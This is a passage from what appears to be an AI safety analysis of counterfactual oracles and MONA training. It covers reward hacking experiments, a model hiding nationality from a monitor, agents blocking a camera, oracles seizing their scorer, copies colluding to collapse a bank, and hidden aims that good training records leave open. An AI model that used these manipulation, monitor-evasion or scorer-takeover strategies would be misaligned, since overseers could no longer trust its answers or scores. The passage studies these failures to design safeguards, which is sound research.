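| ingratiating | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.5 |

If the oracle's utility is the two-day total, a path runs from Monday's answer through the examiner's goodwill and Tuesday's judgement to Tuesday's reward. Everitt and colleagues draw a similar path in their diagram of reward modelling, in which developers train a model on human feedback and use it to compute rewards. The agent's actions influence the feedback, which influences later rewards.

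Sampling weakens this effect if the examiner reads only the selected answers, but perhaps not enough. Suppose her goodwill lasts for 1,000 more answers and *p* = 0.01. If she reads an ingratiating answer, the oracle loses 0.05 at once and gains about 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 later.

A designer can remove the incentive to build goodwill for Tuesday by crediting each answer only with its own approval. Tuesday's reward is then not a utility node in the analysis of Monday's answer, and the ingratiating answer scores 0.65, less than the honest one. Monday's answer can still affect the examiner's goodwill, but only as a side effect. This assumes that training produces an agent that optimizes only for the current episode, which needs a separate check. This also leaves the incentive to sway Monday's judgement, so a flattering answer that scores 0.8 on the day still outscores an honest one.

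### Approval before the results are known

*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method based on this way of giving credit. The method does not use random sampling, but the experiments compare judgements that ignore an action's results with judgements that depend on them.

The target is multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a strategy that its designers would not want, and which needs at least two steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to increase the sum of its present and future rewards, so an early step can prepare a later trick. MONA trains each action only on

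$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

Farquhar and colleagues draw a causal influence diagram for each kind of training. Under ordinary training, every later reward is a utility node, and the action can affect each of them through the states that follow it, so the diagram admits an ICI on every later state and reward. In MONA's diagram, only the action's own two rewards count, so the diagram admits an ICI only on them and on the state immediately after the action. They state in their theorem that the agents *have* these incentives, but their proof uses the path criterion, which shows only that the diagrams admit them. The proof does show that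 the MONA agent has no ICI on later states or rewards.

The overseer's approval is one of the variables the agent may gain by influencing. The paper acknowledges that a MONA agent could benefit from making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The same incentive exists when the examiner rates the oracle's reasons before the results.

### Three experiments

In each experiment, both kinds of training used the same rewards. They differed in whether later rewards also counted towards earlier steps.

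In the programming experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model earned less reward during training, but its programs did better on the held-back tests. The researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected how it learned.

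The loan experiment tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten version. The monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

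With ordinary training, the model scored almost perfectly and rarely triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 70%, and the same change did not affect its performance.

One result suggests that the penalty did not teach the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers mistakenly reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid it, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

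The last experiment used a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both and collect the reward twice. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera, while a fully myopic MONA agent pushed in a single box as intended. The approval came from a policy that the researchers already knew to behave properly. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to do well, but too long a horizon brought back the reward hacking.

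### When approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues also ran a version of the loan experiment in which approval for rewriting an application depended on the quality of the loan decision that a frozen model made after reading the rewrite. The model in training still received credit only for its own step, but it learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on that signal.

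In the causal diagram, the rewriting affects the frozen model's decision, which affects the approval, so a path still runs through the outcome even without the later rewards. Short-sighted credit removes the incentive to influence later judgements, but it can't remove the incentive to influence an outcome that the present judgement depends on.

The outcome can also influence approval through a forecast. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who asks a prediction market how well an action will work. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without explaining how the model would achieve it. The overseer would then approve the trick without understanding it. Farquhar and colleagues regard approval as safer when it depends on reasons the overseer can follow herself.

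In their *MONA* blog post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah suggest that an overseer could spend thousands of hours researching the likely consequences of one action. Nobody could do this for every action, but it might be practical for a random sample.

The size of a step matters too. A commenter on the post recommends letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, to avoid simple mistakes such as approving a click on the wrong link. This adds a short causal path from the action through its result to the approval. It is probably harmless when the result is a new web page, but not when a single step can start a bank run.

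### What early approval costs

An overseer can't approve of a good plan that she doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought it was a blunder until after the game, so MONA would have had difficulty teaching it.

A MONA agent can nevertheless outperform its overseers. Suppose the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would earn if she took over after it. The paper proves that an agent that always chooses the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it can choose what she would have done or something better.

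MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming experiment, for example, the model could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this. MONA also does not guarantee that a multi-step hack will never occur, since the first step may happen to look good on its own. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a search for hacks, and in 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems then in use.

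Heath (2026) returned to the grid experiment in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In data released with the original paper, a neural network trained in the ordinary way hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, these figures were 0% and 99.9%. But MONA's approval came from a policy known to be good, which a designer facing a new task wouldn't have. Heath replaced that policy with two simple classifiers that estimated, for each action, the probabilities of intended behaviour and of hacking. The approval was the difference between these two probabilities.

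The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack the reward, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

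## Checking the evaluator and the environment

An output can sway any evaluator who reads it, so the safest schemes hide the output and leave the scoring to a program. Their safety depends on certain arrows being absent from the causal diagram, and the designer has to keep the corresponding influences out of the real setup. Holtman points out that a causal model can be either a theory or a specification. In his example, a player throws two dice and adds up the numbers. If the player throws two ones and records a score of 12, the model is wrong if it is a theory, but if it is a specification, the player has broken the rules. The diagram of a counterfactual oracle is a specification. If people read an answer that should have been erased, the proof about the oracle's incentives is still correct, but it no longer applies to the system in use.

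| Assumption | Arrow that it rules out |
|---|---|
| Nobody reads an erased answer | from the answer to the bank, in scored episodes |
| The reward for an unscored episode stays at zero | from the world to the reward, in unscored episodes |
| The scorer and its source of facts are sound | from the answer to the scorer or to the record of events |
| The answer can't affect the coin | from the answer to the coin |
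| No other oracle fills the gap | from another oracle's answer to the bank, in scored episodes |
| Depositors don't react to silence | from the missing answer to the bank |

### Leaks and the size of the prize

Let *q* be the chance that people read an answer that the coin has selected for erasure. In a scored episode, "fail" earns 0.1 + 0.85*q* on average, because a leaked warning raises the bank's chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.95. "Survive" earns 0.9 whether or not it leaks. "Fail" is the better answer only if *q* exceeds 0.8/0.85, or about 0.94, so the oracle would still answer "survive" if half of the answers selected for erasure leaked.

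The bank oracle tolerates so much leakage because a leak adds little to its reward. Suppose instead that a leaked "fail" led to the oracle controlling its scorer and collecting a reward of 100. The expected reward for "fail" would then be 0.1(1 − *q*) + 100*q*, which exceeds 0.9 once *q* is above about 0.8%.

| What "fail" earns if it leaks | Leakage above which "fail" is the best answer |
|---|---|
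| 0.95 | 94% |
| 10 | 8.1% |
| 100 | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00008% |

In general, suppose an honest answer earns *h*, and a manipulative one earns *a* if it stays hidden and *M* if it leaks. The manipulative answer has the higher expected reward when *q*, the probability of a leak, exceeds (*h* − *a*)/(*M* − *a*). A designer can raise this threshold by making *M* smaller. For example, capping the oracle's reward at 1 would raise it to 89%. But the cap has to hold even after a takeover of the scorer, so it can't be a setting in the scorer's software.

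The other way to raise the threshold is to keep *h* − *a* large, so that manipulation lowers the oracle's accuracy whenever the answer stays hidden. An oracle that writes freely can avoid this loss by giving the honest answer and adding a persuasive paragraph that the scorer ignores. Then *h* − *a* is zero, and any leakage makes the paragraph worthwhile. The answer should therefore contain only what the scorer scores.

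The sampling probability *p* does not affect these thresholds, but it matters for unscored episodes, where people normally read the answer. Let *r* be the chance that, after people read "fail", someone replaces the reward of zero with 100. At *p* = 0.01, the average reward is 0.009 for "survive" and 0.001 + 99*r* for "fail", so "fail" has the higher average if *r* is above about one in 12,000. This is why it matters that Armstrong and O'Rourke's procedure ends the episode before anyone reads the answer. The designers also have to close the record of rewards at that point so that nobody can revise it later.

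Leaks are hard to detect from their effects. A program could replace some of the hidden answers with random ones, leave those episodes out of training, and compare what happens to the banks. If nobody reads the hidden answers, banks should fail equally often after a random "fail" and a random "survive". Leakage of *q* creates a gap of 0.85*q* between the two failure rates, or 0.0085 when *q* is 1%. Distinguishing that gap from chance would take about 10,000 episodes of each kind, and any false warning that leaked could start a bank run. When the prize is large, designers are better off inspecting the route the answer takes, which should involve as few machines and people as possible.

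Developers can also learn hidden answers from scores. If the bank survives and a developer sees a score of zero, she knows the hidden answer was "fail". By then the week is over, but she may treat the bank differently afterwards. Developers can avoid this by looking only at averages over many episodes.

### A scorer that the answer can't corrupt

Armstrong and O'Rourke claim safety for their design only if the automatic scorer cannot be manipulated. The designers also have to choose in advance the source from which the scorer learns what happened to the bank. Wei Dai adds that the oracle's output should stay isolated until the scorer needs it. The simple distance measure he recommends also helps, because a program that compares two numbers is much harder to manipulate than one that interprets text.

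Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected in a reply to Wei Dai that even this scorer is a physical system, and the oracle's predictions could in principle affect it. Making the scorer hard to hack has the same problem as confining an AI to a box, because the designers are still running a system that looks for ways around their precautions. Wei Dai asked whether the risk was at least much smaller than in ordinary reinforcement learning. He later added a note to his post saying he had changed his mind about its claim that reward hacking "can't happen" with these precautions.

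Both are partly right. Erasure shifts the burden of resisting manipulation from people, who can't be made immune to it, to a small program that engineers can test. But the calculation for leaks applies here too. If an answer otherwise as bad as "fail" could take control of the scorer and earn 100, it would need to succeed only 0.8% of the time to be the best answer. Secrecy also makes such attempts harder to notice, because nobody is allowed to read the erased answers.

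A designer can remove one way for the answer to influence the recorded outcome by having a separate machine record what happened to the bank before the scorer opens the answer. To test for the forbidden causal arrow from answer to outcome, an engineer can rerun old episodes with the answers swapped. The record of events should stay the same, and only the scores should change.

Random errors in the record do little harm. If the source reports the wrong fate with probability *e*, regardless of the oracle's answer, "survive" earns 0.9 − 0.8*e* and "fail" earns 0.1 + 0.8*e*. "Survive" remains the better answer as long as the source is wrong less than half the time.

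Deliberate errors are worse. Wei Dai describes a "reward takeover", in which the oracle predicts that a hostile agent will control its training signal and gives answers that benefit that agent. Suppose a speculator bets against the bank and can make the source report a failure in most scored episodes. The oracle then scores best by answering "fail". When people read this answer in unscored episodes, the bank collapses and the speculator collects his winnings. The path test does not detect this problem, because the oracle has no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the bank's fate and is only predicting a corrupt record. The designers could catch the fraud by comparing the source with others, and prevent it by using the majority verdict of several sources that no one person can alter.

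### A coin that the answer can't influence

If the answer *o* can change the chance of being scored, the expected reward becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid o] = P(E \mid o)\;\mathbb{E}[S(F,o) \mid E]$$

where E is again the event that the coin selects the episode. The first factor no longer cancels when we compare answers, and it matters whether the scores are positive or negative. With positive scores, the oracle gains from being selected. With penalties, it gains from avoiding selection.

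Suppose the coin selects "survive" 1% of the time and may select "fail" at a different rate. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0 under positive scoring, compared with 0 and −1 under penalties.

| Chance that "fail" is scored | Positive scores: "fail" | Positive scores: "survive" | Penalties: "fail" | Penalties: "survive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | **0.009** | **−0.0009** | −0.001 |
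| 1% | 0.001 | **0.009** | −0.009 | **−0.001** |
| 10% | **0.01** | 0.009 | −0.09 | **−0.001** |

The better answer under each rule is in bold. Well-meaning staff could produce either of the unequal rates. An operator who glances at the answers might think it irresponsible to hide a warning from depositors and cancel most of those erasures, as in the top row. Under penalties, the oracle then learns to give warnings because they are scored less often. An auditor might instead select warnings more often in order to check them carefully, as in the bottom row. Under positive scores, the oracle then learns to give warnings because they are scored more often.

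The same problem affects numerical forecasts. The scores 2*Fo* − *o*² and −(*F* − *o*)², where *o* is the forecast and *F* the actual result, reward the same forecast if the oracle can't influence the coin, but not if it can. Suppose a company will certainly make 6 if nobody reads the forecast, and a forecast of 9 would double the chance of being scored from 1% to 2%. Under the first rule, the honest forecast scores 36 and the exaggerated one 27. Their averages are 0.36 and 0.54, so the oracle exaggerates. Under the second rule, the averages are 0 and −0.18, so it answers honestly.

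A program can check for this fault by counting how often the coin selects each answer. If it selects 10 out of 1,000 "survive" answers and 100 out of 1,000 "fail" answers, something is wrong. If the designers want to select some answers more often, they can divide each score by the probability of selecting that answer. A correct "fail" in the bottom row would then score 10 and a correct "survive" 100, which restores the averages of 0.1 and 0.9. This correction needs the true probabilities, so it doesn't help against an unknown influence.

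If the designers make the random draw before the oracle answers, the answer can't affect the result, but the oracle might find out the result. If they draw afterwards, the oracle can't know the result when it answers but might influence it. To reduce both risks, they can draw and seal one random number before the answer, draw another after it, add the two, and keep only the fractional part. The oracle would then have to know the first number and influence the second to control the outcome.

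Giving unscored episodes a zero can disrupt training even with a fair coin. At *p* = 0.01, the learning algorithm receives a zero in 99 out of 100 episodes, whatever the oracle answers. A zero looks like a wrong answer under positive scoring and like a right answer under penalties. The zeros don't change which answer has the higher average score, but they can make the useful feedback hard to detect. Skipping the training step in unscored episodes is simpler.

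A new oracle also needs many scored episodes before anyone relies on it. If it starts by choosing at random, half of its answers are "fail", and each such warning that people read makes the bank fail with probability 0.95. At *p* = 0.01, collecting 100 scored answers would mean publishing about 9,900 others. A designer can avoid this by starting with *p* = 1, so that nobody reads the oracle's answers until it has learned the task, and lowering *p* later.

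Christiano asked whether the oracle needs a reward. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) replied that a system that only predicts the next item in a sequence can follow the counterfactual approach without a utility function. Such a predictor has no reward to gain or lose by being selected, but its training data still depend on the coin.

### Several oracles and one bank

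Suppose two companies ask separate oracles about the same bank, and each company flips its own coin to erase its oracle's answer with probability *p* = 0.01. When the first oracle's answer is erased, people still read the second oracle's answer 99% of the time. The first oracle therefore has to predict what will happen to the bank when depositors are probably reading the second oracle's forecast.

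| What the second oracle answers | Chance of failure when the first oracle's answer is hidden | First oracle's score for "fail" | First oracle's score for "survive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "survive" | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.9** |
| "fail" | 0.9415 | **0.9415** | 0.0585 |

There are two self-consistent outcomes: both oracles answer "survive", or both answer "fail". In each case, neither oracle can do better by changing only its own answer. If both answer "survive", the bank is as safe as if nobody had asked. If both answer "fail", people almost always read the warning and take it seriously. Neither oracle has an ICI on the bank's fate, because nobody reads its answer when it is scored. Yet by both answering "fail", they together bring down the bank and score slightly more than if both had answered "survive".

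The bad outcome is self-consistent whenever *p* is below about 0.53, but two oracles that start by answering "survive" will not necessarily reach it. The first oracle should switch to "fail" only if the second gives that answer more than about 48% of the time. But a month in which many banks really were failing could lead both to answer "fail" more often than that, and they might keep doing so after the crisis ended.

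Comparing banks for which both answers were hidden with banks for which only one was hidden would expose the problem, but with independent coin flips, both answers are hidden for only one question in 10,000. The better repair is a single coin flip that hides both answers or neither. In a scored episode, the bank then fails with probability 0.1 whatever the oracles say, so "fail" earns 0.1 and "survive" is the only self-consistent answer. Rival companies would have to agree to share the coin flip, or a regulator could run it for all of them.

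A single oracle can create the same problem. Suppose people ask it every day whether the bank will fail within a week. If the coin hides Monday's answer, they can still read Tuesday's, which affects the outcome used to score Monday's. One coin flip should therefore cover every question about that bank until the outcome is known.

The same reasoning explains why Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking a second oracle a question after the coin has erased the first one's answer. If the first oracle expects this, it predicts 𝔼(F | E₁), the outcome given that only its own answer is hidden. The designers want 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the outcome given that both answers are hidden.

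In an online discussion of the design in *Oracle paper*, a reader suggested that the oracle could instead assume that people would ignore all of its future answers, so that nobody would have to stop them from asking again. A co-author replied that the oracle would then be predicting a world in which someone asks again and again and never gets an answer. That is very unlikely (at *p* = 0.01, three erasures in a row happen once in a million times), and the person would probably be very frustrated. Their behaviour would then influence every answer the oracle gave. The co-author preferred to limit repeated questions.

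The choice of counterfactual also matters. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* distinguishes between an oracle that predicts the real world and one that predicts a counterfactual world, but there are many possible counterfactual worlds. If an oracle predicts a world in which it doesn't exist, it may predict that people with an important question would build another oracle and act on its answer. It is safer for the oracle to predict a world in which nobody reads any oracle's answer to the question.

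### When people react to silence

Erasure removes the answer, but depositors who are used to a weekly forecast for their bank may notice that it is missing and take that as a bad sign. If their withdrawals raise the chance of failure above one half in weeks without a forecast, the oracle scores best by answering "fail". People then read "fail" in all the other weeks, and the bank's chance of failure rises to 0.95.

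A missing forecast gives depositors no reason to worry as long as only a fair coin determines which answers are withheld. But suppose that 5% of the answers are warnings and that nervous officials quietly withhold half of the warnings they see. At *p* = 0.01, the coin hides 1% of answers and the officials hide about another 2.5%. A missing forecast then has a 73% chance of having been a warning, so it is sensible for depositors to withdraw their money. The people who run the scheme must therefore never withhold an answer for any reason other than the coin.

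To test whether withholding an answer has an effect, a designer can compare banks whose answers were erased with similar banks that the oracle was never asked about. If the two groups fail at different rates, the designer can keep secret which banks the oracle is assessing, or publish a bank's ordinary credit rating in place of the missing answer. With the rating published, the oracle predicts what happens when people see only the rating, which is probably closer to what depositors would otherwise have known.

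Even if silence has no effect, readers may change the outcome, as they did for the 26 fictional companies. If the oracle's answers are right much less often in unscored episodes than in scored ones, people should receive each answer with a note that it is a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts on it.

### Questions that only an action can settle

The scorer can check a prediction about a medical treatment only if someone tries the treatment. If the oracle has to choose between two treatments for a patient, the scorer can check at most one of its predictions.

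Economists have studied this problem in *decision markets*, where experts predict the result of each available action before someone chooses one. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy. Each expert earns a score for improving on the previous prediction, but only for the investment the company chooses.

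| Investment | Chance of profit in the current prediction | Chance of profit in the expert's view |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

If the last expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because her prediction for wind is the same as the current one. If she falsely claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company chooses solar, which she knows is the worse investment. She then expects to earn 2/9 for her more accurate prediction about solar.

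Chen and colleagues prove that, in such a market, honesty can be every expert's single best strategy only if each action has some chance of being chosen, because predictions about an action that is never chosen are never tested. They also show that choosing the action at random and dividing each score by the chosen action's probability restores honesty. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be graded and those less likely to be graded count for more.

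In the energy example, suppose the company chooses wind with probability 0.99 and solar with probability 0.01. Dividing by 0.01 multiplies any score for solar by 100, so an honest expert's expected score for her solar prediction is 0.01 × 100 × 2/9 = 2/9. This is the same however likely the company is to choose solar, so she can no longer gain by steering the company towards it. Claiming that wind can't make a profit now loses her 8/25 on average, which leaves her with an expected loss of about 0.1.

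To keep the expert honest, the company must sometimes make an investment that it believes is worse, and the payments become more extreme. An expert who could have won or lost at most 2/3 on solar now wins or loses about 67. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, shows that the largest possible loss for whoever runs the market grows without limit as the chance of any action approaches zero. An AI system's scores cost no money, but a score that is usually zero and occasionally enormous makes training noisy.

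The counterfactual oracle can use the same idea but limit the random choices to scored episodes. When the coin selects a patient, nobody reads the oracle's recommendation, and the doctor picks one of the two treatments at random. The oracle earns 1 if the doctor picks the treatment the oracle recommended and the patient recovers, and 0 otherwise. If the treatments cure 60% and 40% of patients and the doctor is equally likely to pick either, recommending the better one earns 0.3*p* on average and recommending the other earns 0.2*p*.

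The correction matters if the draw is uneven. Suppose the doctor draws the better treatment 10% of the time. Without the correction, recommending it earns an average of 0.06*p* and recommending the worse treatment earns 0.36*p*, so the oracle recommends the treatment the doctor usually gives. Dividing by the probability of the draw changes the averages to 0.6*p* and 0.4*p*.

At *p* = 0.01 and with an even draw, one patient in 200 receives the treatment that the oracle considers worse. Doctors may accept this if they don't know which treatment is better, as in an ordinary clinical trial. For choosing between research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke instead suggest funding the oracle's choice alongside a random one and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does. They intended this for their oracle with a short list of harmless answers. This method restores the path from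 the answer through the world to the reward, because people act on an answer that also earns a score.

Some actions are too harmful to draw at random. A regulator might want to know what would happen to a sound bank if people read a prediction that it would fail. To score an oracle's answer, someone would occasionally have to publish that prediction.

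## Checking the agent: how it reasons and what training produced

A scheme can have a fair coin, a sound scorer and no leaks, and still fail because of the agent inside it. The proof that a counterfactual oracle answers honestly assumes an agent that believes the diagram, reasons about the effects of its answer by following the arrows, and maximises only the current episode's score. Everitt and colleagues also assume perfect rationality, which they call almost always unrealistic but defend as the limit that agents approach as they become more intelligent. Designers can build the coin and the scorer to a specification, but the agent comes from training, so they have to find out what training produced.

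### What the oracle believes

An agent chooses its answer using its own picture of causes and effects, which may differ from the designers'. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, distinguish an agent's subjective causal model from an objective model of its surroundings. In an example they borrow from the philosophy of action, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model the pedestrian and the uncle were different people, so he did not kill his uncle intentionally.

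The bank oracle's most important belief is about whether people read erased answers. If it is certain that they do, it expects "fail" to score 0.95 and "survive" to score 0.9, so it answers "fail" in every episode. The erased answers do no harm, but when only 1% of answers are erased (*p* = 0.01), people read the other 99%, and those answers start bank runs.

| Do people read erased answers? | What the oracle believes | Its answer | Average score in scored episodes | Chance that the bank fails in unscored episodes |
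|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | they don't | "survive" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| no | they do | "fail" | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| yes | they don't | "survive" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| yes | they do | "fail" | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The designers' diagram is accurate in both of the first two rows, and for a scored episode it contains no path from the answer through the bank to the score. In the second row, however, the oracle believes a different diagram that does contain this path, and the diagram it believes is the one that predicts its behaviour. The oracle therefore again has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the bank's fate, even though the erasure works correctly.

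Training tends to correct the mistake in the second row, because the oracle loses 0.8 in every scored episode by making it. In the third row the mistake protects the bank, but training still works against it, because the oracle would gain 0.05 by learning the truth. This makes an oracle's ignorance an unreliable safeguard. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers an extreme version, an oracle that doesn't know it exists, and argues that it would be safer but hard to build, because it might infer its own existence from a simple fact such as "machines can make predictions".

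Some false beliefs survive because they never lower the oracle's score. One example is the belief that someone will read a persuasive paragraph, if the oracle can add it without making its answer less accurate. False beliefs about rare cases are also hard to correct. Suppose the oracle wrongly believes that officials always read its answers about the country's largest bank, and one question in 1,000 concerns that bank. At *p* = 0.01, only one episode in 100,000 can correct the belief.

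Partial beliefs have the same thresholds as partial leaks. The oracle switches to "fail" if it assigns a probability above about 94% to people reading an erased answer, or above 0.8% if it also expects a prize of 100. A designer who has sealed every leak therefore still needs to know whether the oracle believes the leaks are sealed. Everitt and colleagues suggest that *networks of influence diagrams*, which have nodes for agents' beliefs, could extend the analysis.

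### When an answer is evidence about other answers

A causal reasoner considers what its answer would bring about, while an evidential reasoner considers what it would expect to be true if it learned that it had given that answer. The two can disagree when copies of an oracle run in several places, because copies that receive the same question tend to give the same answer without either one causing the other. Everitt and colleagues say that causal influence diagrams "effectively assume that agents follow causal decision theory", which recommends causal reasoning.

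Suppose another company uses a copy of the bank oracle and flips its own coin, with the same *p* of 0.01. If the first oracle answers "survive", it expects the copy to answer "survive" too. If it answers "fail", it expects the copy to answer "fail" with probability *r*. When the first oracle's answer is hidden, people still read the copy's answer 99% of the time, so an evidential reasoner expects "fail" to score 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.85*r*.

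| How the first oracle reasons | Expected score of "fail" | Expected score of "survive" | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causally, expecting "survive" from the copy | 0.1 | 0.9 | "survive" |
| Evidentially, with *r* = 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.9 | "survive" |
| Evidentially, with *r* = 1 | 0.94 | 0.9 | "fail" |

The switch happens at an *r* of about 0.95, which is hard for two similar programs to reach but easy for two exact copies. In the last row, the oracle prefers "fail" even though it knows that nobody will read its own answer. Its copy reasons the same way, and together they cause the bank to fail. Two unrelated oracles can also produce this outcome, but a causal reasoner that expects the other to answer "survive" has no reason to be the first to answer "fail".

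An ordinary diagram does not show this because it has no arrow from one copy's answer to the other's. If an analyst instead treats the rule that both copies follow as the decision, a path runs from the rule through the second copy's answer and the bank's fate to the first copy's score, so the diagram admits an ICI on the bank's fate. Using a single coin flip to decide whether to hide both answers or neither breaks this path.

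A coin flip that decides whether to hide the oracle's answer cannot hide answers people have already read. An oracle that reasons evidentially might treat its prediction today that a bank will fail as a sign that it made the same prediction last week about another bank that owes this one money. Showing the oracle last week's answer removes that inference, because today's choice then tells it nothing new about the past, but this does not help with answers still to come. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that such an oracle can act as if it cared about other episodes when it cares only about the current one. It might give a slightly worse prediction now because that choice indicates that its past and future copies are making similar sacrifices that benefit every copy. The paper suggests this is most likely when the oracle expects more questions before the first one resolves.

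They hope training will produce causal reasoners by default, but don't claim to know how to make that happen. If no prediction affected the outcomes of the training questions, a clever evidential reasoner gives the same answers as a causal one, so we can't tell them apart by their scores.

### An oracle that waits to be read

Hiding answers by coin flip seems only to delay the disaster. An oracle could give the same harmful answer to every question, and somebody would eventually read it, however often the coin hid it. If reading it leads to the oracle's release, the oracle can then collect as much reward as it likes.

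The standard reply is that the reward is episodic. When people are going to read an answer, the episode ends first, with a reward of zero, and nothing later affects any episode's score. An oracle that maximises each score separately gains nothing by waiting, and it loses 0.8 on average whenever the coin selects a "fail" about a sound bank.

The reply is right about the reward, which the designers define, but they don't get to define what the trained oracle cares about. Suppose that having people read "fail" instead of "survive" is worth *v* to the oracle, on a scale where a right answer in a scored episode is worth 1. The oracle then prefers "fail" when

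$$(1-p)\,v > 0.8\,p$$

| Sampling probability *p* | Value of *v* above which "fail" pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.089 |
| 0.01 | 0.0081 |
| 0.001 | 0.0008 |

If an oracle's only goal is its score, *p* cancels out, so designers can make it small without weakening the incentive to be honest. But if the oracle has any other interest in being read, a small *p* makes it easier for that interest to outweigh the incentive. At *p* = 0.01, an interest worth less than a hundredth of a right answer is enough.

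An oracle that adds up its scores over many episodes acquires that interest from the scoring alone. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that an oracle maximising its total accuracy would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one minimising its total error would benefit if people stopped asking. Suppose that each warning people read leads worried depositors to ask *k* more questions, and that each question adds an average of 0.9*p* to the oracle's score. Then *v* is 0.9*pk*, and the condition becomes 0.9*k*(1 − *p*) > 0.8. At *p* = 0.01, the oracle prefers "fail" if *k* is more than about 0.9, so one extra question per warning is enough. Raising *p* barely helps until it is large enough to hide a substantial share of the answers.

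Training discourages the answer "fail" about a sound bank, because that answer tends to earn a low score when it is scored. But at *p* = 0.01, people read 99 such answers on average before the coin selects the first one for scoring. The correction also requires the oracle to give its harmful answer in the episodes that the coin selects, which it will do if it can't tell them apart from the rest.

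### What a good record leaves open

An oracle with an excellent record in scored episodes might have any of several aims. *Inner alignment* is the AI safety term for the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the aim its training was meant to instil. Three possible aims for the bank oracle are hard to tell apart.

| What the oracle aims for | In ordinary scored episodes | If it could tamper with the scorer | If it could change the bank's fate |
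|---|---|---|---|
| A high number from the scoring machine | answers honestly | does so | does so |
| A real match between its answer and the outcome | answers honestly | leaves it alone | does so |
| The best match, treating the outcome as beyond its control | answers honestly | leaves it alone | leaves it alone |

Aiming for the second row, an oracle that aims to be accurate regardless of what the machine prints, isn't enough to answer Alex Turner's worry about the scorer, because such an oracle could also make its answer right by changing the outcome. Only the third aim is safe, but it is strange because the oracle would have to aim for accuracy and yet keep acting as if it couldn't influence the outcome, even after discovering that it could.

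Wei Dai's precautions, an isolated answer and a scorer that only measures a distance, are meant to keep the oracle from finding such opportunities in training. To the extent that they succeed, oracles with any of the three aims earn the same scores, so the scores don't favor the safe one. Which aim emerges then depends on which is easiest for the algorithm to learn.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* makes a more hopeful argument. Suppose an event has two self-confirming forecasts, 80% and 30%, each of which produces the probability it states. Under the quadratic score these earn 0.68 and 0.58 on average, so an oracle that maximises its expected score picks 80%. An oracle that reports its honest estimate has no preference between them. On past data, where forecasts had no effect, the two oracles behave identically. The authors think training is more likely to produce the honest oracle because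 it is simpler. Both oracles must estimate probabilities, but only the score-maximiser must also calculate what to report. They present this as plausible but have no experiment to support it.

They also distinguish an oracle that aims for its forecast to be accurate when made from one that aims for the forecast to look accurate in hindsight. The second kind would use any later opportunity to make its old forecasts come true. The training data contain no such opportunities, so the two oracles' training records again match.

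Even if an oracle has no hidden aim, its record proves less than it seems to. If 500 scored answers include no unjustified warnings, we can be 95% confident that such warnings make up less than about 0.6% of all answers. But when only 1% of answers are scored and the rest are read (*p* = 0.01), people will have read about 49,500 answers by then, and up to about 300 of those could have been unjustified warnings.

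### Learning procedures that reveal an incentive

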